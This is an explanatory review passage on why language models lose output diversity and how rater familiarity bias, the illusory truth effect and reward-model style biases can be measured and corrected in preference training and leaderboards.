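The format of a request can change how varied a model's answers are, even without further training. Assistants normally receive requests inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' answers to the same instructions with and without these markers. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. Llama 3 8B's endings to one set of short stories were twice as varied without the template, scoring 0.38 rather than 0.19 on a measure of difference in meaning.

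One of the five models was trained on example answers but not on preferences, and the variety of its story endings also rose without the template, from 0.39 to 0.56. The template effect therefore does not require preference labels. In models that have had preference training, though, the template may trigger behavior learned at that stage. Yun and colleagues also found that models do better on mathematics and on following precise instructions when the format matches their training, so removing the template makes them worse at these tasks.

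### Why so many characters are called Elias

Some of the best-known habits of language models do not fit typicality bias, which should make a model settle on what is already common in human writing. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using five simple prompts. They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of the same 11 words. Half the stories featured a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias.

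"Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in these stories as in contemporary novels. It was also rare in the fiction that the Olmo 3 base model was trained on, at about four uses per million words. A base model could still assign the name a high probability in a particular kind of story, but sharpening what is common in human fiction would be more likely to produce names like Jack or Mary. Zhang and colleagues' own illustration of mode collapse has the same problem. Three stories from one prompt all begin with the disappearance of a woman called Elara, a name that Hamilton and Mimno found in 13% of their stories but almost never in novels.

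The later training data only partly explain this. Of about 79,000 stories that Olmo 3 saw after its base training, 3,053 contained one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers in the preference data, so their figures do not show whether stories about Elias were preferred more often than rejected. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but did not test, that training teaches models to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the other stories, which leaves the lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

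Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested 20 models and found that when they banned the overused names, the models began to overuse others, which were less often real names. Models therefore seem to have a general tendency to concentrate on a few choices. Typicality bias could strengthen this tendency, which does not depend on the first name being typical.

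### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Making a model choose words more randomly can restore variety, but it also introduces mistakes. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, examined 14 models and found that they gave too much probability to a few acceptable next words and did not reliably rank the other acceptable words above unacceptable ones.

Zhang and colleagues instead change the prompt, a method they call verbalized sampling. They ask the model for five responses, each with a probability, and tell it to sample them at random from the full range of possible responses. In another version, they ask only for responses with a probability below 10%. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most likely joke, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes gives the most likely distribution, which may resemble the one the base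 model learned.

They compared this with asking for one response at a time and with asking for a plain list of five. The first three rows of the table give an automatic variety score from 0 to 100, averaged over several models. The last three rows give people's ratings of pairs of responses, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | Plain list | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
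| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model to list several responses with their probabilities, made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by an automatic score. Larger models gained more, while smaller ones lost some quality with the basic version of the prompt. Asking for a list without probabilities produced 59% to 89% of the gain in that score. People saw a similar pattern for jokes, but for poems and stories, most of the improvement they noticed came only when the prompt asked for probabilities.

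Asking for probabilities seems to help less with simple questions that have many correct answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for a plain list, or worse. With up to 100 answers per question, adding probabilities to the list request lowered GPT-4o's coverage of the possible answers from 92.8% to 87.2% but raised a small Llama model's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8%.

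Verbalized sampling also keeps no record from one request to the next, so a model may offer the same five names to thousands of people. Mozo Quesada and colleagues combined the method with a running count of the names already used. The model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes several sets of names with probabilities, and a program favours sets that have appeared less often. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Leaving blanks and asking for several sets achieved most of this reduction, cutting the original rate by 89% without the count.

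### What the remedy reveals about the cause

The success of verbalized sampling shows that a narrowed model can still produce varied answers, an ability that training could have erased. But it doesn't show what caused the narrowing. The method works by asking for something other than a single best answer, so it would work equally well if the cause were example answers, chat templates or the training objective.

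A varied list may also come from a model's ability to predict how much people's answers vary. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people in psychology experiments, notes that repeated answers measure the variation in a model's own output, while a stated distribution is its prediction of the variation among people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated distributions were much closer to people's answers than its repeated answers were. On text tasks, the median difference from the human distribution was 0.11 for stated distributions and 0.29 for repeated answers. A model can therefore predict that people would give many different answers and still give the same one every time.

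The Tulu 3 models give slightly more specific evidence. During DPO, the variety of poems written one at a time fell by half, but with verbalized sampling it stayed at about 30%. This fits Zhang and colleagues' idea that preference training sharpens the choice of a single answer. The same result would also occur if the DPO data consisted mostly of requests for one answer, and so had little effect on how the model writes lists.

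A better test would be to train two copies of the same model on preference labels that differ only in how often the more typical of two equally good answers wins. If the copy trained on the more biased labels gave less varied answers of the same quality, typicality bias would have to be part of the cause, and the size of the difference would show how large a part. No published study appears to have done this with text. The closest result comes from image generators. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reducing a reward model's biases during training made images more varied and also raised their human preference scores. Biases in a reward model can therefore narrow a generator's output, but they may not be preferences for the typical and may not have come from raters.

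## What rater instructions can and cannot correct

If raters favour familiar text, the simplest remedy would be to tell them not to. Psychologists have tested such instructions mainly against the illusory truth effect, using trivia, news headlines and product claims. Their participants were not choosing between model answers, so the results are only an indirect guide, but they show which instructions change people's judgements and when people need to receive them.

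### Judging truth at first reading

In a typical experiment, people read statements on subjects they probably know little about. Later they rate the truth of these statements and new ones, mixed together. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, it found that people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time.

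The table shows how the effect varied with what people did, how long they had and what the researchers told them.

| Stage | Condition | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | Just read or listened | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.60) |
| First reading | Did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 (0.34 to 0.50) |
| First reading | Judged whether each statement was true | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) |
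| First reading | No warning that some statements were false | 0.44 (0.32 to 0.57) |
| First reading | Warning that some statements were false | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) |
| First reading | Up to five seconds per statement | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.52) |
| First reading | More than five seconds | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.63) |
| Later judgement | No warning | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.49) |
| Later judgement | Warning | 0.38 (0.27 to 0.48) |
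| Later judgement | Up to five seconds per statement | 0.42 (0.19 to 0.64) |
| Later judgement | More than five seconds | 0.27 (−0.02 to 0.56) |

These figures come from different studies, so Ye and colleagues also estimated each condition's influence with the others held constant. Judging truth at first reading still lowered the effect substantially, by 0.32 compared with an unrelated task and by 0.46 compared with just reading. Warnings made no detectable difference at either stage, and neither did the time people had for the later judgement. Longer first readings were associated with a larger effect, but this result depended on how the researchers filled in missing statistics.

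Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues found the same contrast in two large experiments that used the same materials (*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, 2025). In one, 527 people read 60 statements about invented brands and later rated them truer than new statements. In the other, 519 people judged the truth of each statement as they first read it, and the effect disappeared. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes rely on their memory of that first judgment instead of on how easy the statement is to read. The benefit of judging truth early may therefore fade as people forget their judgments, and Bell and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effect returned when people waited a week before the final ratings.

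To reduce the effect of prior exposure, the question people answer at first reading has to be about truth. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Brashier and colleagues describe an experiment in which the effect disappeared if people had first rated how true the statements were, but not if they had rated how interesting they were. "Which answer do you prefer?" is arguably closer to the question about interest.

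Turning statements into questions also reduces the effect of repetition on judged truth. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) had 100 people read trivia either as statements or as questions, both at first reading and when judging truth. Repetition had a significant effect only on the group that read statements. In a second experiment with 325 people, questions greatly reduced the effect, even for people who saw them only at first reading, but did not remove it.

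### Warnings about falsehoods and warnings about the bias

Ye and colleagues excluded experiments designed to reduce the effect, so the warnings in their analysis are mostly routine notes that some statements are false. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I’ll Tell You is True*, tested such notes directly. They showed people 36 trivia claims, half of them false, and later asked them to rate the truth of those claims and 36 new ones. The table gives the share of claims that people rated as more likely true than false.

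| Delay before rating | Warning that half the claims were false | New claims | Repeated claims | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to six days | None | 51.2% | 70.1% | 18.9 |
| Three to six days | Before first reading | 51.3% | 60.2% | 9.0 |
| 20 minutes | None | 47.9% | 78.5% | 30.6 |
| 20 minutes | Only before rating | 45.9% | 80.4% | 34.5 |
| 20 minutes | Before first reading and before rating | 52.9% | 65.1% | 12.2 |

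A warning before the first reading more than halved the gap, but a warning given only before the rating did not reduce it. This seems to contradict the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, which found no benefit from early warnings. Jalbert and colleagues have better evidence about cause because they assigned people to the warnings at random. Ye and colleagues compared studies that differed in other ways, and could tell whether people had received an early warning for only 204 of the 366 results. Ye and colleagues also suggest that a warning adds little when people are already judging truth. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, confirmed that telling people half the statements are false lowers the credibility of repeated statements but not of new ones.

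A developer worried about familiarity would more likely warn raters about the bias itself. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) explained the truth effect to participants and asked them to prevent it. In their first experiment they advised people to consider whether they had already seen a statement, but the warning did not significantly reduce the effect. Of the 31 people whose strategies they report, only 17 had followed the advice. The others had mostly relied on what they knew, thought for longer or given neutral ratings.

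In the next experiment, Nadarevic and Aßfalg added comprehension questions about the warning, and reminders to apply it. This time the warning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A sentence in a long guideline document is more like the earlier warning, which failed. Developers who want a warning to work should probably test raters' understanding of it and repeat it during the job.

### Familiarity that began before the job

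Most raters had read phrases like "in line with the seasons" years before they started labelling. It is too late to have them judge the truth of the sentences where they first saw those phrases, or to warn them before that first reading. Developers can still give instructions when raters compare answers, but the evidence that this helps is weaker. In Jalbert and colleagues' experiment, a brief warning just before the judgement had no effect. Nadarevic and Aßfalg gave a more thorough warning, also after people had read the statements, and it worked only in part.

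Asking raters to think about accuracy isn't enough either. Repetition influenced people in these experiments even though they were rating truth, and Ye and colleagues cite research in which the effect persisted when participants had an incentive to be accurate.

Instructions may help more with the familiarity that raters develop during the job. If several answers in one week claim that leap days exist because the Earth's spin is slowing, a rater who checks the claim the first time should be less likely to accept it later. The answers need not use the same words, because Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between repeating a claim exactly and repeating its general meaning.

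General scepticism is unlikely to change many choices between two answers. Navarrete and colleagues found that people rated both repeated and new statements as less credible when they appeared among obviously false ones. If a batch of bad answers made a rater more suspicious of everything, both answers in a pair would seem less credible and the difference between them would stay the same. To correct for familiarity, an instruction has to affect the familiar answer more than the unfamiliar one.

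It is less clear whether instructions can change how much raters like familiar wording. The experiment with background music suggests that an instruction can affect liking if it gives people another explanation for their reaction, but raters have no such outside explanation for their reaction to an answer's wording. Jalbert and colleagues also note that stressing accuracy reduces the effects of print and typeface more than those of repetition.

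### Separate scores for accuracy, clarity and originality

OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT and the sample scale in Lambert's book make clarity part of one overall judgement, while HelpSteer's raters scored several qualities separately. Under all three, raters must still decide for themselves whether an answer is clear or merely familiar.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clear writing, because raters may otherwise judge by whichever quality they happen to notice. If a project needs one overall choice, they suggest telling raters how to weigh the qualities, for example by putting accuracy before fluency. They did not test either recommendation.

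An instruction to put accuracy first helps only if the rater notices the error. A rater who believes the fluent but wrong answer about the Earth's slowing spin can follow the instruction and still choose that answer. Raters may also fail to score each quality independently, as the close match between HelpSteer's correctness and helpfulness scores suggests.

One solution is to have different people score accuracy and clarity. Whoever scores accuracy could work from a plain list of the answer's claims, so that the answer's style has less influence. For the leap-year answers, the list would say that a year is about a quarter of a day longer than 365 days and that an extra day every four years makes up the difference. Separate scoring would need at least twice as many judgements per answer, and someone would have to write the lists. If a model wrote them, it might leave out or correct the mistake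 the rater was supposed to find.

Originality is harder to score because a rater has to know what is common to recognise what is new. That may be why readers gave ChatGPT's imitation poems so much credit for originality. Showing raters several typical answers to the same prompt might help, but it would also make those answers more familiar. It would be safer to show them after the rater has chosen a preferred response, and then ask for a separate originality score.

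### Checking claims before choosing

Developers could require raters to check an answer's claims before choosing, instead of asking them how accurate it seems. Following Mattavelli and colleagues, developers could have the labelling screen present each claim as a question, such as "Do we add leap days because the Earth's spin is slowing?" This would take little effort, but the benefit would probably be smaller than the one seen with trivia, since raters would usually have read the answer first.

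Raters also need a way to find out what is true. Jalbert and colleagues cite research suggesting that judging truth early may protect people only against false claims they know enough to reject. A rater without that knowledge would have to look the claim up. If choosing between two answers takes five minutes and checking takes another 20, the same budget buys a fifth as many labels. Checking only the claims on which the answers disagree would save time but miss errors that appear in both.

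A narrower question can also make the task easier. That may be one reason people did so well in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, but nobody in the study answered a broader question for comparison.

Fact-checking doesn't help when both answers are correct, as in the original leap-year explanations. Many preference labels now concern style, so even perfect fact-checking would leave much of the problem unsolved.

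### "Unsure" options and ties

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters who have no clear preference choose options such as "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty, and suggest that developers track how often raters do so. They cite survey research in which the pattern of answers changed dramatically once people could say they didn't know. A tie should be a separate option, because finding two answers equally good is different from being unable to judge a medical claim.

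Suppose raters have no real preference in 400 of 1,000 comparisons and choose the more familiar answer in 60% of those. In the other 600, they choose the familiar answer half the time. The familiar answer then wins 54% of all comparisons. If raters call a tie in half of the 400, it wins 52.5% of the remaining 800 comparisons. The developer has 200 fewer choices to learn from, though the ties may still be useful.

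The benefit of an "unsure" option depends on raters recognising that they have no preference. A rater to whom the easier text seems better will not call a tie. Raters might also use "unsure" to avoid difficult comparisons, which would leave fewer labels on subjects where accuracy is hard to judge.

### Experts, time and breaks

Experts can reject smooth but wrong answers in their own field, as visitors who knew Spanish did with mistranslations. But knowledge does not fully protect them from the illusory truth effect. Jalbert and colleagues note that people may accept a claim that feels true without doing the harder thinking needed to reject it, even if they know enough to do so. Experts have also read more of their field's stock phrases than anyone else, and lawyers seem to have been swayed by document length. Experts are therefore most useful for judging accuracy, but they cost more and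 are harder to recruit.

Choosing raters by background or personality would probably help less. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict how inconsistent people's harm ratings were from factors including age, education, politics and psychological traits, and found only small effects. This work does not directly address familiarity, but it suggests that a simple profile of a reliable rater would be hard to find.

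Raters who are short of time can't look things up, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend realistic deadlines, reviews of unusually fast work, and pay that does not penalise careful raters. More time alone may not reduce the influence of familiarity, however, since the meta-analysis found no reliable benefit from spending longer on truth judgements. Developers should pay for extra time if raters will use it to check claims or work through a difficult answer.

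Breaks might help with tiredness and boredom but are unlikely to make a phrase unfamiliar again. In the meta-analysis, repetition still raised truth ratings by about 0.25 standard deviations after more than a week. Moving raters between projects would limit how often they see the phrases one model uses most, but it would not affect phrases they already knew. Raters would also have to learn new guidelines with each move, and may judge less consistently until they get used to the new task.

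### When the correction goes too far

A warning about familiarity can make people doubt familiar claims that are true. Jalbert and colleagues' early warnings lowered belief in repeated claims but did not make people better at telling true claims from false ones. One of Nadarevic and Aßfalg's participants reported doing something similar: "I erred on the false side for repeated statements I was not sure about." A rater who did the same would mark down the stock leap-year answer for using a common explanation, even though the explanation is correct.

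Nadarevic and Aßfalg found no evidence that people overcorrected on average. Oppenheimer's readers did seem to overcorrect for streaky print, but they could see what made the text hard to read. Raters can't tell how much of their preference comes from familiarity, so they don't know how much to discount.

Suppose familiarity adds 0.4 to an answer's score in the Bradley–Terry model, and a warning leads raters to subtract 0.8 from that score. If two answers are equally good, the familiar one would win 60% of the time without the warning and 40% with it, so the bias would be equally large in the opposite direction. If the familiar answer were better by 0.4, it should win 60% of the time, but with the warning it would win only half the time.

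An instruction such as "don't reward commonplace answers" is risky because it applies to every prompt, including requests for a simple explanation. It could also lead raters to reward odd wording for its own sake. A safer instruction would be: "If the answers are equally accurate, useful and clear, don't choose one just because it sounds familiar. Call it a tie." For creative requests, raters could separately judge whether the answer offers a new idea that works.

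Developers could test whether instructions reduce the familiarity effect by randomly assigning raters to the usual guidelines, the same guidelines with a short note about familiarity, or a fuller explanation with questions and reminders. All three groups would judge some pairs that differ only in how familiar the wording is, some in which the familiar version is clearer, and some in which the familiar version contains an error. A good instruction would bring choices in the first kind of pair closer to 50% without making raters reject familiar answers that are better. If raters with the usual guidelines chose the familiar version in 57% of those pairs, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 52% would require about 1,550 independent comparisons per group.

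Developers could also hide such pairs in ordinary work to see whether the instruction keeps working. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a similar check for consistency, in which repeated items make up 5% to 8% of each rater's work. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Exact repeats would miss a rater who reliably chooses the smoother answer, so a test of familiarity needs reworded versions, which cost more to prepare. They estimate that 1,000 pairs of reworded items would take two to four hours of skilled work, or at most about 14 seconds a pair. Rewriting whole answers while keeping them equally clear and accurate would surely take much longer.

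## Correcting for familiarity when labels are combined and reward models are trained

Developers can try to correct for familiarity when they combine raters' labels, train the reward model or use its scores. A label doesn't record why the rater chose an answer, so any correction needs information beyond the label itself.

### More raters, same bias

Suppose an unusual answer is better than a familiar one by 0.3 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but familiarity adds 0.5 to the familiar answer's score. The familiar answer is then ahead by 0.2, and a single rater picks it 55% of the time. Taking a majority vote of more raters makes the result worse, because voting averages out quirks that differ from rater to rater but not a bias they all share. A majority of 101 independent raters picks the familiar answer about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 picks it more than 99.9% of the time. If the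 raters had judged on merit alone, a majority of 101 would have picked the unusual answer 93% of the time.

Some projects give more weight to raters who agree with the others. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method starts from the majority's choices, estimates how often each rater matches them, gives more weight to those who match more often, and repeats these steps until the results settle. It works well against carelessness, because careless raters disagree with everyone. But it also gives less weight to raters who aren't swayed by familiar wording, because they disagree with the majority too.

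Suppose ten raters compare pairs in which the unusual answer is always better. Eight raters pick the familiar answer 70% of the time and two pick it 30% of the time. The consensus will nearly always be the familiar answer, so the program rates the eight as about 70% accurate and the two as about 30% accurate. Each rater's weight is the logarithm of their estimated odds of being right, so the eight get 0.85 each and the two get −0.85 each. The program therefore counts the votes of the two best raters as evidence for the opposite answer. In a real dataset, the two would agree with the others on many other pairs, so they would more likely lose influence than have their votes reversed.

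*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that no analysis of the votes alone can solve this. Votes can show how much raters' biases differ, as long as the raters have judged enough of the same comparisons, but not how much bias all raters share. Suppose one rater leans towards familiar answers by 0.7 and another by 0.3. Familiar answers may be no better, in which case these numbers are the raters' biases. Or familiar answers may be better by 0.3, in which case the biases are 0.4 and 0. Both explanations predict the same votes.

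Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a few judgements from people known to be unbiased could determine the shared level of bias. For familiarity, those people are hard to identify, since nearly everyone has read a lot of stock phrases. Tests of what readers learn from each answer may work better, because they don't depend on anyone's preference.

### Adding familiarity to the formula

Developers can measure how typical each answer is and include this in the Bradley–Terry model:

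P(A chosen) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + α × (ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)) + γ × (s(A) − s(B))).

Here ℓ is an answer's average log-likelihood per token, s is a style feature such as length, and r is the part of the score that neither explains. Each further style feature would add a term. Developers fit all the terms together, then score answers with r alone. Statisticians adjust for home advantage in sport in much the same way. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) lists other influences the formula could include, such as the judge's experience, time limits and the order in which the items appear.

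Suppose raters prefer one answer 60% of the time, and it is 0.6 nats per token more predictable than the other. The 60% corresponds to a score difference of 0.405. With the α of 0.57 that Zhang and colleagues estimated from HelpSteer, typicality accounts for 0.342 of this (0.57 × 0.6). The remaining 0.063 corresponds to a preference of about 52%. The ends of the confidence interval for α give 54% and 49%, so the uncertainty in α alone can change which answer wins in a comparison this close.

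Public leaderboards already make this kind of adjustment for style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the formula that ranks AI models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

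The website, now called Arena, has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method for its own votes. The size of the adjustment depends on which votes are used. *RSI Arena* reports a length coefficient of 0.17 in its first stage of voting and 0.39 in its second, though the intervals for the two stages overlap. Arena published a coefficient of 0.25 in 2024. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the website returned to the unadjusted formula for ranking search tools in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. A developer who estimated α from short stories should therefore not expect it to hold for medical advice.

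In May 2026 Arena also added a term to correct for visitors' tendency to pick the answer on the left in one type of comparison. This correction is much safer than one for typicality. Position doesn't affect an answer's quality, so correcting for it can't remove any merit.

The adjustment is also harder to make in a reward model than on a leaderboard. A leaderboard gives each AI model a single score, so the adjustment can be estimated by comparing votes on that model's longer and shorter answers. A reward model scores every answer separately, and it may have inherited an ability to recognise predictable text from its base model. Training could therefore build the preference for typical text into r and leave α near zero, while fitting the labels just as well. Developers could prevent this by measuring α in a separate experiment and holding it fixed during training.

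### When typical answers really are better

The adjustment treats everything correlated with typicality as bias. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.57 is bias, and the rest arises because typical answers are clearer or contain fewer mistakes. In the 60% example, bias then accounts for 0.12 of the score difference, and unbiased raters would prefer the typical answer 57% of the time. The adjusted figure of 52% is five points too low, which is a larger error than in the original labels, which are three points too high.

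The error grows with the difference in predictability. If only 10% of raters choose a garbled answer over a normal one, and the garbled answer is 3 nats per token less predictable, removing the typicality term adds 1.7 to its relative score and raises its predicted share of choices to 38%. Differences this large occur, since 3 nats is a little over two standard deviations for all pairs in HelpSteer. A language model trained on these scores could learn to write garbled text. Capping the adjustment would reduce this risk, as would estimating α from pairs of answers that editors had made equally good.

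Adjustments can greatly change the rankings on leaderboards for ordinary chat, and they are difficult to check. On compar:IA, the French voting website, switching on style control in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. In a separate analysis of the website's votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for formatting, length and wording moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

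They then compared the rankings with tests of ability that don't involve voting. The unadjusted ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting alone lowered this to 0.70, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.64. The ranking adjusted for formatting also correlated less than the unadjusted one with the six other benchmarks, although none of these differences was clearly larger than chance.

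One possible reason is that better models also format their answers more carefully, so the adjustment removes a sign of quality. Benchmarks are not a perfect standard either, because a model can be good at mathematics and still explain it badly. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. Developers could similarly train one reward model with the adjustment and one without, and have people examine the answers that the two rank differently. Arena gives a similar warning about its later adjustment for emotional tone, because answers with a positive tone may also be better.

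### Corrections during training

Developers can instead change the training data so that a feature no longer predicts which answer won, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with pairs in which only the worse answer had the feature. For typicality, the more familiar answer would need to be the worse one in some pairs and the better one in others, or the reward model would learn to score odd text higher. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a method that reweights existing pairs. The method estimates how giving each pair more weight would change the reward model's errors on a set of test pairs, calculates the weights that should produce the desired change, and retrains the reward model with them.

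Ferrara and colleagues keep the preference pairs unchanged and modify DPO. During training, they add a term for the raters' bias towards a chosen feature, such as length, and then discard it. If raters generally prefer long answers, the term accounts for part of the choice when a rater picks a long one, so the model learns less from it. The model learns more when a rater picks a short answer despite that preference.

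The first test of the correction used simulated raters, so the true bias was known. Every answer ended with a signature, and most of the raters favoured answers signed with a woman's name. Before training, a small Qwen model signed with women's names half the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to 96%, and the corrected version to only about 55%. Across two kinds of name and two models, the correction removed between 81% and 95% of the shift.

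The correction did less well with real raters. In MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements from 227 raters, ordinary DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and the correction removed about half of that increase. Removing more might not be better, since some of the longer answers presumably deserved to win. An older method designed to correct for length removed 77% of the increase, but the trained model then favoured shorter answers more than the raters' labels justified.

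This approach can handle any feature that a program can calculate from the answer, which would include log-likelihood. But the developer must name the feature in advance and decide how common it should be in the model's output. By default, the correction keeps the feature as common as it was before preference training. For typicality, that would be reasonable if the starting model writes with enough variety, but much of the loss of variety happens earlier, while models learn from example answers, and this correction would not undo it.

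Another idea is to train a model judge that writes out its reasons. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, had a model write several judgements of each pair, then trained it to prefer the judgements that matched the human label. For creative writing, the resulting judge predicted human choices 72.4% of the time, compared with 69.4% for an ordinary reward model. They argue that giving reasons makes a judge less sensitive to biases in the data. The method seems unlikely to help much with a bias that most raters share, because the training counts a judgement as correct whenever it matches the rater's choice, even if the rater chose the answer for its familiar wording.

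### Corrections to a finished reward model

The simplest way to correct a finished reward model is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score for each character or token. Post-hoc calibration is more flexible and subtracts the estimated average score of answers of about the same length. Developers can also build a correction into the reward model's design, as in ODIN (2024), which adds a separate output to keep length apart from the rest of the score.

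Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change the reward model's internal calculations while it scores an answer. They look for neurons, the small units that make up the model, whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and words shared with the prompt. They then fix each of these neurons at its median, so it has the same value for both answers being compared. This changed 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and less than 0.1% in another, FsfairX.

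The table shows how often each version scored the better answer higher on RM-Bench, a test that uses pairs of answers in which the better one is sometimes more elaborate in style and sometimes plainer. A reward model unaffected by style would do equally well on both kinds of pair.

| Reward model | Correction | Better answer is more elaborate | Better answer is plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
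| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Post-hoc calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Fixed neurons | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Post-hoc calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Post-hoc calibration almost eliminated GRM's preference for elaborate answers, but it gave FsfairX a preference for plain ones. FsfairX's overall score stayed the same to one decimal place, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the reversal. Fixing the neurons changed very little on this test, which is the main reason it did little harm.

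Shinoda and colleagues also used the reward models to label new pairs and trained two language models on the labels. They compared the results on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges answers. Fixing the neurons raised the length-adjusted win rate in all four combinations of reward model and language model, in one case from 37.5% to 41.9%. In all four, the simple length penalty raised the adjusted win rate further but lowered the unadjusted one.

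It is unclear why fixing the neurons helped. With FsfairX, the longer answer won 63.2% of the new labels before the change and 63.4% after it, so the improvement probably didn't come from reducing length bias. The method is causal in that it intervenes on the neurons, but it selects them by correlation. A neuron that responds to length may also respond to completeness, and fixing it would remove both signals.

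This could be a serious problem when correcting for typicality. Wang and colleagues used a base model's predictions to judge whether answers were coherent, and a reward model may detect incoherent text in a similar way. Fixing the neurons that respond to predictability could make the reward model worse at recognising incoherent text.

All of these methods need someone to choose the features. *BiasReducer* (2026) partly automates this by finding which predefined features matter most in each new dataset and editing the reward model accordingly.

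### When one bias replaces another

In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues show that removing one bias can strengthen another. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the score for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

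The likely reason is that qualifications take up space. A model can shorten "This is probably because of the calendar reform, though sources differ" by cutting "probably" and "though sources differ", and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. The penalty and the reward model therefore both pushed the model towards overconfidence.

In other experiments, correcting for length also made other stylistic features more common. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on GRM's labels, both length corrections raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer, from 0.50 to 0.66 with the penalty and to 0.62 with calibration. Ferrara and colleagues found that the older method of correcting for length, at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share containing markdown to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

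The usual tests of a reward model can miss such effects because they use a fixed set of answers, whereas training changes which answers the language model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction, with the same results on a fixed test, can succeed, overcorrect or cause a substitution, depending on which language model developers then train. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. They also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none was published with enough evidence to rule out these failures.

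They then retested post-hoc calibration by using reward models to pick the best of several answers. Calibration cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers to one set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original one.

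They recommend training at least two different language models against the corrected scores, or having the reward model choose among the models' answers, then measuring the answers' length, confidence and sycophancy as well as their quality. A test of a typicality correction should also track jargon and broken sentences, since both make text less predictable. Longer answers tend to be more predictable per token, so a correction for typicality might act partly as a length penalty.

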